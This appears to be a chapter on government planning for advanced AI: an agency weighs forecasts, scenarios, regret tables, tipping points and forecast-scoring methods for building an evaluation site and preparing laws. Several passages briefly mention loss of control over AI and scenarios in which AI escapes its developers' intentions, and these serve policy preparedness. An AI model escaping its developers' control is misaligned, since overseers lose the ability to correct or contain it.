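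The agency also writes one storyline, a month-by-month version of the Three closed laboratories scenario from the accident in 2032 to the new law in 2033. Nobody expects events to happen as written, but while writing the storyline, the staff find that no one in government would have the authority to ask the company what its system had done, and that the agency's evaluators would need security clearances that take nine months to obtain. They add both to the list of problems to fix before 2030 and do not use the storyline's dates in the budget.

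## Testing decisions against the forecasts and scenarios

The agency has forecasts for the nearer years and scenarios for the 2030s, but it hasn't yet used them to choose between plans. Its largest choice concerns the secure computing site, which takes about a year to design and two more to build. The agency could wait until the need is clear, build the whole site now, or build in stages, paying for design and planning permission now and starting construction only when a trigger is reached. All figures about the choice are illustrative.

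### Stress-testing a plan

Stress-testing means supposing that a scenario has come true and working out what would happen to a plan. The Government Office for Science advises policymakers to ask which features of each scenario would help or hinder a policy, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to start, stop or change today. It suggests giving priority to actions that are useful in more than one scenario.

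The agency's plan for 2035 consists of the site, 50 evaluators and a thorough examination of every finished model before release. A different part of this plan fails in each of the agency's three scenarios.

| Scenario | Where the plan fails | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Many modest systems | Users modify models after release, and the agency never sees the copies | Automated checks on systems already in use |
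| Three closed laboratories | People can't fully judge the systems' work, and legal access comes only after an accident | Automated checks, and an earlier law |
| The long queue | Fifty evaluators can't examine 40 systems a year | Automated checks, and a rule on when an update counts as a new model |

A larger building alone would not fix any of these failures. The site is still worth considering because automated checks need secure computing power, but the agency changes the design to give more space to computers and less to desks.

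The Office also recommends testing plans against shocks, such as policies that unexpectedly fail, trends that stop, and unforeseen events. In one of its examples, agreed checks on AI systems fail because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses. This would undermine much of the agency's work, so the agency sets aside some money for responding to harm that its tests miss.

A third exercise, backcasting, starts from a preferred future and works backwards to the present. If the agency wants continuous outside checks on all frontier systems by 2035, it might need a law by 2032, a working pilot by 2029 and a first trial in 2027. This timeline shows what to start first, but not what happens if a step fails, so the agency should stress-test it.

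### Losses and regrets

The agency compares the three ways of building by estimating the losses from each in three futures for the years around 2030. In the slow future, investors withdraw and several developers merge. In the trend future, task horizons keep doubling every four to seven months. In the jump future, one developer's systems replace its researchers. The losses, in millions of pounds, include wasted spending and a rough value for the harm from examinations the agency can't carry out.

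| Plan | Slow | Trend | Jump | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Build now | 30 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 22 |
| Build in stages | 10 | 15 | 55 | 15 | 21.5 |

A plan's regret in a given future is how much more it loses than the best plan for that future. In the jump, the best plan is to build now, which loses 40, so waiting has a regret of 60 and staging a regret of 15. Across all the futures, staging's largest regret is smaller than any other plan's, and the agency can work this out without assigning probabilities to the futures.

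The expected losses use weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, so the figure for staging is 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.2 × 55 = 21.5. Staging's lead over building now is too small to be meaningful. Building now would come out ahead, at 24 against 25.75, with the weights that the panel gave to slow, steady and fast progress in the early 2030s (25, 45 and 30 per cent). Either set of weights rules out waiting, but neither gives a firm reason to choose between staging and building now.

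A different weakness of regret is that it depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the agency adds a giant site that would lose 90 in the slow future, 60 in the trend future and nothing in the jump. The site's largest regret is 90, so the agency would not choose it. But the best result in the jump is now 0, which raises the largest regret to 55 for staging and 40 for building now, so building now becomes the preferred plan. The agency should check that its choice doesn't depend on a plan that nobody would adopt.

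The estimates of loss are also open to dispute. Sarma and colleagues discuss the common argument that preparing too little for advanced AI would be worse than preparing too much. They object that, taken to extremes, it can justify almost any precaution, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe, while the harms of excessive caution are spread out and easy to overlook. The table helps to limit the argument because a larger loss from waiting doesn't affect every choice. If waiting lost 1,000 in the jump instead of 100, waiting would look even worse, but the choice between staging and building now would stay the same.

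The case for staging depends heavily on a timely trigger, because a delay would increase its losses in the jump. If the trigger fires late and staging loses more than 70 there, its regret exceeds 30, and building now has the smaller maximum regret. On expected loss, with the original weights, building now becomes the better choice at a lower threshold, once staging loses more than 57.5 in the jump.

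### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Three futures may not include the combination of circumstances that would make a plan fail. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The government's preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as happened with COVID-19.

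Robust decision making is a method for finding such gaps. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future. An analyst proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Propose a plan and say what would count as failure.
2. Run the plan through a model under many combinations of assumptions, often thousands.
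3. Look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

The agency can do a small version of this on a spreadsheet. It varies the number of submissions in 2030 from 3 to 20 and assumes that automation saves either a third of staff time or none, which gives 36 combinations. Fifty evaluators can examine six systems a year without automation and nine with it, so the plan works in 11 of the 36. The combinations are not equally likely, so this does not mean the plan has a 31 per cent chance of success. The exercise is useful because it shows when the plan fails, which is above nine submissions, or above six if automation doesn't work.

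The agency then adds 25 trained contractors it can call on when needed. This raises the limits to 13 submissions with automation and nine without, and the plan now works in 18 combinations. The agency needs a probability only at this point, and it can ask the panel a narrow question: how likely are more than 13 submissions in 2030? The agency may accept the risk if the answer is 5 per cent, but at 40 per cent the plan needs another change.

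Water planners have used the method on a much larger scale. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes how seven American states worked together, using it to look for ways to make the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable. They had physical models of rivers and long records of flow, which AI planners lack. The search also finds only failures that the model can represent. The agency's spreadsheet does not include modified copies of AI models, so it could not have revealed the problem in the Many modest systems scenario.

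### Adaptive pathways and real options

Some plans work well for years until conditions change too much. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) describes an approach in which a planner sets out a strategic vision, commits to short-term actions and establishes a framework for later ones. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call the point at which an action no longer achieves its objectives an adaptation tipping point. Planners often draw the possible sequences of actions as a metro map, with stations marking where they can switch from one sequence to another.

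The limits from the spreadsheet are tipping points for the agency.

| Way of working | Tipping point | Next step | Time to prepare it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 evaluators without automation | More than 6 submissions a year | Automate part of each examination | 12–18 months |
| 50 evaluators with automation | More than 9 | Bring in 25 contractors | 9 months, for security clearance |
| Evaluators, automation and contractors | More than 13 | Continuous automated checks at the new site | 3 years |

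If the automation trial fails, the agency can go straight to contractors, which raises its limit from six to nine. The map also shows that the last step takes the longest to prepare, so the agency has to start preparing it while the earlier ways of working are still adequate. The Dutch have faced the same problem with floods. According to ClimateChangePost, the defences they began after a disastrous flood took about half a century to complete, so they have to decide now, although projections of sea-level rise remain highly uncertain.

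A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take some step later. The agency's option to buy land is one, and paying for the design and planning permission creates another, since the agency can stop there. Analysts try to estimate what such a right is worth. Compared with building now, staging saves £20 million in the slow future but loses £5 million more in the trend future and £15 million more in the jump. With weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, the expected saving is £6 million and the expected extra loss is £5.5 million. If the agency's option cost over £0.5 million more, building now would be cheaper on average.

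An option is worth most when the possible outcomes differ widely and the agency will learn something useful before it has to decide. If it learns nothing, it has paid only to delay the decision. Unlike many financial options, an option on an agency's site has no market price to check the estimate against, so its valuation depends entirely on the disputed weights and losses.

### When a warning comes too late

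A trigger is useful only if the warning comes earlier than the time needed to act:

warning time ≥ time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the action

The warning time is the time between systems reaching the trigger and the agency needing the result. Suppose the agency will need the site once AI systems can complete projects of 100,000 hours, which would occupy a team of 25 for two years, and it sets the trigger at a 50 per cent task horizon of 100 hours. The two lengths differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings.

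The agency tests systems twice a year, so it may take six months to notice a change. It then needs two months to decide and 24 to build. The total is 32 months if design and permission are already complete, or 44 if it has prepared nothing.

| Doubling time after the trigger | Warning time | With the design ready | With no preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 70 months | 38 months to spare | 26 months to spare |
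| 4 months | 40 months | 8 months to spare | 4 months late |
| 2 months | 20 months | 12 months late | 24 months late |

Much of the first stage's value comes from shortening the time needed to act, but in the jump even this is not enough. Testing every month instead of every six months would cut the delay from 12 months to seven, and would probably cost much less than faster construction. The agency would need to rent secure premises for the remaining seven months. Without them, staging might well lose more than 70.

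The same trigger is too cautious if progress is slow, because the agency would start building more than three years before it had to. The date on which systems reach 100 hours helps distinguish the two cases, since the fast path gets there in about February 2027 and the slow path near the end of that year. If the trigger is met by the middle of 2027, the agency should build as soon as the design is ready. If it is met later, the agency has time to check the pace again before spending the money.

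Passing a law can take even longer than constructing a building. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. If an agency waits for a dangerous internal system before asking for legal access, the whole warning time could easily run out before the law passes. Drafting the bill in advance, like designing the site in advance, leaves less to do after the trigger.

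### Choosing signposts

A good signpost has to change early enough, differ between scenarios, and be visible to people outside the companies. Few measures meet all three conditions. Submissions, for example, are easy to count, but their number rises only after developers have built the systems.

The first of the two triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest is autonomous completion of multiweek software projects. Outsiders could observe this fairly well, since the agency's set of 40- to 100-hour tasks reaches the lower end of this range. But the agency can test only systems it can access. If a company uses a system internally for six months before submitting it, the eight months to spare on the four-month path shrink to two.

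The second trigger, substantial automation of more than half of AI research, is much harder to observe. Many of the most informative measures are proprietary, such as how many experiments AI agents run, how they fail, and how much of the code or experimental design they produce. METR's researchers had to spend weeks inside one company, with its permission, to learn a good deal about it. Even with full access, they would have to decide what "half" refers to. If AI does 60 of 100 research jobs, but those jobs used to take only 30 per cent of the researchers' time, the company has passed the threshold by number of jobs but is well short of it by share of time. The agency therefore relies on the quarterly reports it has requested from developers.

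Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessment, but warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about their significance when systems reach them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Mengesha and colleagues add that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block action, as it has in climate negotiations.

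This history could also support firmer commitments, since a milestone without an agreed response is easy to ignore. The agency makes cheap, reversible responses automatic and leaves expensive ones to judgement. When a system reaches 100 hours, monthly testing begins immediately, and the board has two months to decide whether to build. If it declines, it must publish its reasons. The agency also adds a signpost for pausing. If two of the largest developers merge or cancel major training runs, it finishes the design but suspends construction.

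### Planning by capability

Capability-based planning starts from what an organisation must be able to do in many possible crises, instead of ranking the crises by likelihood. A capability here is something a government can do, not an ability of an AI system. Defence and homeland security planners use the approach, and Mengesha and colleagues adapted it to AI in August 2026.

They began with four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no axes, which gives eight combinations, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. The axes for loss of control are whether access to the technology is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself recursively. If several scenarios fitted the same combination, they took the most severe. They spread the scenarios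 out because an unplanned collection can distort the results. For example, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios the United States once used concerned terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities leaned towards terrorism too.

Each capability combines an action with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for instance, together mean cutting off a system that is already in use. The researchers judged each capability in each scenario by asking:

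- Does the crisis create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it change the outcome?
- How much harm would using it do to others?

A government can then choose its own decision rule. It could use a "no-regret" rule, which counts the scenarios where a capability helps without doing severe harm, or a stricter rule, which counts only those where the capability changes the course of the crisis.

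Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. The strict rule produced a very different ranking. Mobilising institutions met it in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing deployed systems. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities assessed were indispensable. If a government had all 12, and each worked independently 90 per cent of the time, the whole response would work only 28 per cent of the time. The researchers judged that existing institutions could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber threats than to the other two threats.

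These results are tentative. The team assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings itself instead of asking a panel of experts. It says it is not strongly committed to the specific ranking. The rules also agree in part because they all require a capability to be at least partly effective, and some count only a subset of the cases that another counts. The advice to settle in advance who leads in each kind of crisis is still sensible, because it takes few resources. The agency found the same gap in crisis leadership when it wrote its storyline.

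Mengesha and colleagues criticise Britain's national risk assessment for leaving out emerging risks that are more than two years away or judged extremely unlikely, and for treating AI as a chronic problem instead of a possible sudden crisis. They also criticise the Government Office for Science's scenarios for exploring possible worlds without concentrating on what the government must be able to do in them. That is a fair description of the scenarios, but the Office made them broad on purpose and asks each department to work out the consequences for its own field. Mengesha and colleagues accept that this kind of exploration may be a necessary first step.

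They also compared their scenarios with the Office's five worlds. Every scenario could occur in at least two of them, though most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. A government that relied only on these scenarios might prepare well for dramatic crises and neglect the slower harms of a world with many modest systems. The method also identifies what a government should be able to do without specifying triggers for funding it, so the agency still needs its signposts and lead times.

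### Whether AI scenarios have changed government decisions

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its first set of AI scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. It does not name a policy that changed as a result. Its most detailed case describes how the health department adapted three scenarios to make a tool for testing its strategies, but reports no decision that changed. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) covers the Office's recommendations and also gives no results.

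This is evidence that officials use AI scenarios, but not that the scenarios have changed what governments do. Departments may have changed plans without announcing it, and the current scenarios date only from June 2026. Even a published change would be hard to attribute to the scenarios, because a department that commissions a study of AI may already be inclined to act.

The evidence that scenarios can influence governments is clearer outside AI, though the influence is not always for the better. Mengesha and colleagues describe how the American planning scenarios of the mid-2000s kept shaping the national list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

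The agency asked its director to write down a preferred plan before the tests began, so that it could see whether its outlook makes a difference. The director chose to build the whole site at once, with room for 80 evaluators. After the tests, the agency decides to pay for the design now, replace half the desks with computing power, start security clearance for 25 contractors and ask the government to name a lead official for AI incidents. It files both versions with the reasons for each change. It also records that it will reverse the decision and start building without waiting for the trigger if it can't secure a right to rent suitable premises at short notice by the time the design is finished.

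## Scoring the forecasts and revising the scenarios

The agency has filed its plan together with the forecasts and scenarios it is based on. Some of them will turn out wrong, and the agency needs to find out which while it can still change the plan. It can score probabilities and ranges against what happens, but it has to judge scenarios differently because nobody claimed that any of them would happen.

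### Scoring probabilities and ranges

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.8² = 0.64 if the event does not happen and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters average their scores over many questions.

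The Brier score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The first part is zero only if the forecaster states the true probability, and it is small for modest errors. Someone who says 80 per cent when the true probability is 70 per cent adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to their expected loss.

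On ForecastBench, a test that compares human and AI forecasters, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). Such scores are comparable only when everyone answers the same questions, since anyone can score well on events that almost never happen. ForecastBench now converts its results to a scale on which always guessing 50 per cent earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100, which makes them easier to read without changing the ranking. The forecasting firm Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

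Forecasters who revise their answers need a rule about which answer to score. Suppose a panel gives an event a 20 per cent chance for nine months and 90 per cent for the last three, and the event then happens. The final answer scores 0.01, but the average score over the year is 0.48. The agency also records the score of the forecast it had when it signed a contract or hired someone, because later revisions could not inform that decision.

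The agency scores its ranges by counting how often they contain the actual result. About eight in ten of its 80 per cent ranges should do so. A forecaster could pass this test with very wide ranges, so the agency also compares their widths. It could not score its range of 100 to 550 hours for the task horizon at the end of 2027 because it had not attached a probability. The agency now gives that range 75 per cent, an illustrative figure that leaves room for a jump, a stall or something it failed to list. It also specifies which version of METR's data it will use to score the forecast, since METR has corrected its figures before.

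### Why twenty forecasts prove little

If the panel makes 20 independent forecasts at 80 per cent and is well calibrated, 16 should come true on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 1.8. A result of 14 is only slightly more than one standard deviation below that average, and a calibrated panel would get 14 or fewer about one time in five. An overconfident panel whose 80 per cent forecasts come true only 70 per cent of the time would average 14, but would get 16 or more about 24 per cent of the time. Twenty forecasts are therefore too few to distinguish reliably between the two panels. With 200 forecasts, a calibrated panel would average 160, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so a result of 140 would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

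Forecasts about AI are rarely independent, which makes the problem worse. One new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use at the same time. In the extreme case where the 20 forecasts form four groups of five, and the forecasts within each group are always right or wrong together, the standard deviation rises from 1.8 to 4.

Many forecasts also never produce a usable result. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 111 questions about AI progress that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. The agency's panel will produce even fewer results. At most three of its five conditional questions can be scored, because four of them form two pairs with opposite conditions. The last answer may not come until 2030.

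The agency could give its panel dozens of short-range questions to build a track record sooner. This would help expose overconfidence, but Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-range, precise questions may not carry over to distant, vague ones. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

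### AI forecasts that have resolved

In August 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest to predict AI scores on four benchmarks, including MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (an exam covering 57 subjects). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that professional superforecasters took part. By the following summer, two of the four results had fallen outside the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges. If the ranges had been accurate and the results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been only about 5 per cent.

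Forecasts for the next year were better in at least one case. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, which he graded in *AI forecasting two years in*. The results for MATH and MMLU were both well inside his range. He had expected slightly too much progress on MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and too little on MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that other forecasters again expected too little progress that year, and that experts expected even less.

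In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the two groups ranked in the opposite order. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of those 38 concerned AI achievements, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
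|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A yes-or-no forecast that gave a 2.3 per cent chance to something that then happened would score 0.95, almost the worst possible. Yet across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The agency should therefore compare its panel's accuracy with that of its own trend lines, as well as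 scoring the panel against events.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So their low forecasts for AI do not reflect a general habit of underestimating technology.

A survey around the end of 2024 gave better results on benchmarks. The AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, to forecast the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened:

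| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
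| Americans naming computers or technological advance as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was clearly too high, though flaws in the test may be part of the reason. If OpenAI's later audit is right, the test has too many faulty problems for any model to score 88 per cent honestly. Epoch AI doubted that flaws explained the result, because other analyses had found fewer errors and 87 per cent of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

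The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure that was months old. But many respondents used growth rates of up to threefold a year, which would have produced only $19.2 billion even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better overall than those who expected it later, so the results do not show which group to trust about 2030.

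Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. Their median probabilities were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for model autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as if respondents had answered 50 per cent each time. OpenAI removed the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework before the year ended, so nobody could score that forecast. A question that relies on a company's internal classification needs a substitute source in case the company drops the classification.

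Experts may still underestimate AI's performance on some tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 on a hard set of programming problems, although GPT-5.2 had already reached 33 per cent.

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, chose tasks closer to ordinary life. In January 2026 she listed five tasks that she gave AI an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave it a 20 per cent chance of managing. She scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad. It had probably also made a passable visual novel and proved results good enough for a leading journal, though perhaps it couldn't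 have written the paper, and it was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply an expected 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 successes by December, so two to four by mid-August is also compatible with her original forecasts. Two AI models that helped her with the scoring gave different answers on whether an AI had already organised a child's birthday party, which shows why forecasters should settle the criteria in advance. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. The same bias probably affects most of the forecasts resolved so far. The record of those forecasts gives the agency good reason to distrust low forecasts of test scores, but much less reason to raise its forecasts of how quickly hospitals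 or ministries will adopt AI.

### Judging a set of scenarios

A reviewer can judge a set of scenarios without scoring it, by asking whether it covered what happened and whether it led people to prepare for the right problems. A set can cover what happened just by being very broad, so the reviewer should also check whether it ruled anything out.

The British scenarios for 2030 offer a chance to try this early, because the Government Office for Science has written them twice. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains a set that officials wrote quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The June 2026 edition compares the two sets in an annex.

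| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1, but companies find new uses for existing systems | AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, with more about the benefits of open models | The scenario now represents a slowdown |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 | Widespread job losses require many firms to use AI |
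| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1 | It absorbs themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | None; Augmented Growth takes its place | A new world of capable, mostly safe AI that leaves most people in work | A better balance of risks and opportunities |

The Office kept its method and main uncertainties, but separated job losses from adoption. It rewrote the evidence and every narrative. Some changes corrected the original logic instead of responding to events. For example, mass job losses with only moderate use of AI were as hard to explain in 2023 as in 2026. The 2023 set also had no favourable world because its writers had deliberately excluded largely benign scenarios.

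In 2023, the low end of the capability scale for 2030 was a gradually improving system limited to "call and response" under human supervision. The 12-hour task horizon of February 2026 was already well beyond that. The Government Office for Science has since raised the bottom of the scale, so a capability score of 1 means something different in each edition. The fall from 3 to 1 in Open Frontier therefore does not show that the Office expects weaker systems.

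The Office also cites market and political changes. Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that it had trained at a fraction of Western costs, and China has since become the leader in models that anyone can download. The 2023 writers had expected a few large companies to stay at the frontier, although in their Wild West scenario many actors ran systems, including authoritarian states. Parts of what happened thus appeared across several scenarios, but a final judgement has to wait until 2030.

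The scenario set did better at raising the right issues. Its findings included three that remain important: the difficulty of testing a general system across all its uses, the power of a few companies, and the need for laws that might cover anyone who adapts an open model. A department using the set to ask how to cope without reliable tests would have asked a good question, but might have overestimated how long it had to find an answer.

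The rewrite also lost two combinations of outcomes. Unpredictable Advanced AI had the highest scores for both capability and access, and a low score of 2 for use. The Office merged it into Take-Off because the two overlapped, and both did involve AI that escapes its developers' intentions. But in Take-Off, only a few actors control the best systems, and adoption is high. The 2026 set therefore has no scenario in which very capable systems are open to everyone, and none that combines high capability with low adoption, the gap that the agency noticed earlier. Before retiring a scenario, planners should list its combination of outcomes and check that another scenario still covers any that matter.

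### How often to revise

The first British set of scenarios is dated January 2024, but the Office published it in April 2025. If task horizons double every four to seven months, they grow between four- and thirteenfold in those 15 months. Departments may have seen drafts, but outside readers got scenarios based on evidence that predated several generations of models. The replacement came 14 months later.

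Other organisations have found a yearly cycle too slow. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments, needed two interim updates in 2025 before its next full edition in February 2026. Sarma and colleagues share this concern and recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

If planners revised everything every month, staff would react to noise, and builders and lawyers couldn't work to a plan that kept changing. It helps to update the parts at different intervals, because adding a test result to a trend line takes an afternoon, while writing a new set of scenarios takes months of workshops and review. The Office tries to make its narratives last longer by describing what people will still do better than AI in 2030, instead of following individual models. A planner can also put the capability figures in an annex, update only that, and state the main text's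 evidence cutoff date on the cover.

Old versions of the forecasts should stay on file. People misremember what they predicted, as Tetlock found with experts on the Soviet Union, and an organisation that overwrites its forecasts cannot check them. Someone outside the team should do the scoring, since even the *AI 2027* team, which was open about its mistakes, had to choose the weights for its own grade.

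The agency repeats a core set of questions unchanged, even when it could now word them better, and adds improved versions beside them. The Forecasting Research Institute does the same with its expert panel.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

AI forecasts can affect how AI develops. Sarma and colleagues describe how optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Moore's law worked this way because the chip industry treated it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A self-fulfilling forecast can be useful when it helps companies and governments coordinate, but its success is weaker evidence of the forecaster's insight if the audience worked to make it come true.

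Warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that developers will wait more than six months for an examination in 2030 if the agency gets no extra money, and a 10 per cent chance if it does. Suppose also that the chance of extra money equals whatever probability of a long wait the agency publishes. If it publishes 40 per cent, the actual chance of a long wait falls to 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 per cent, so the warning looks exaggerated. The only figure that remains accurate after publication is about 31 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and no agency could know the effect of its forecast so precisely.)

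Conditional forecasts largely avoid this problem. The agency publishes both figures, 40 per cent without the money and 10 per cent with it, and scores only the one whose condition is met. It also records what people did in response, so that nobody later mistakes a successful warning for a false alarm. For questions that developers could influence, such as scores on the agency's own tests, it seals the forecasts and publishes them only after the questions resolve, because a developer might treat a predicted score as a target and train for the test.

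### The agency's review calendar

The agency sets a different schedule for each band. The intervals are illustrative, but they reflect how quickly the evidence changes and how much work a revision takes.

| Band | Routine check | Full revision | What brings the revision forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend band, to the end of 2027 | Every three months: add new results and count how many fell inside their ranges | Every six months: refit the trends and move the band's boundary if necessary | A result outside the range, or a correction to the data |
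| Conditional band, 2028–2030 | Every six months: the panel answers the core questions again, and an outsider scores any that have closed | Every year: replace questions that no longer affect a decision | A vote in parliament, a merger or the result of the automation trial |
| Scenario band, 2031–2035 | Every year: list important events that no scenario contained | Every two years: rebuild the set, and publish it within three months of the evidence date | One of the agency's triggers, or an event that makes a scenario impossible |

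Each review ends with a decision to keep or change a specific part of the plan. If new evidence changes a probability but doesn't change any decision, the agency records the new figure and keeps the plan as it is.

The panel also answers 20 practice questions a year, all of which resolve within twelve months. Suppose 14 of its first 20 forecasts made at 80 per cent come true, and in five of the six misses AI moved faster than the panel expected. If misses were equally likely in either direction, at least five of six would underestimate progress about 11 per cent of the time. This evidence is too weak to justify adjusting the panel's probabilities by formula. The agency instead shows the panellists the trend line before their final answers and asks anyone who expects slower progress than the trend to write down what will cause it.
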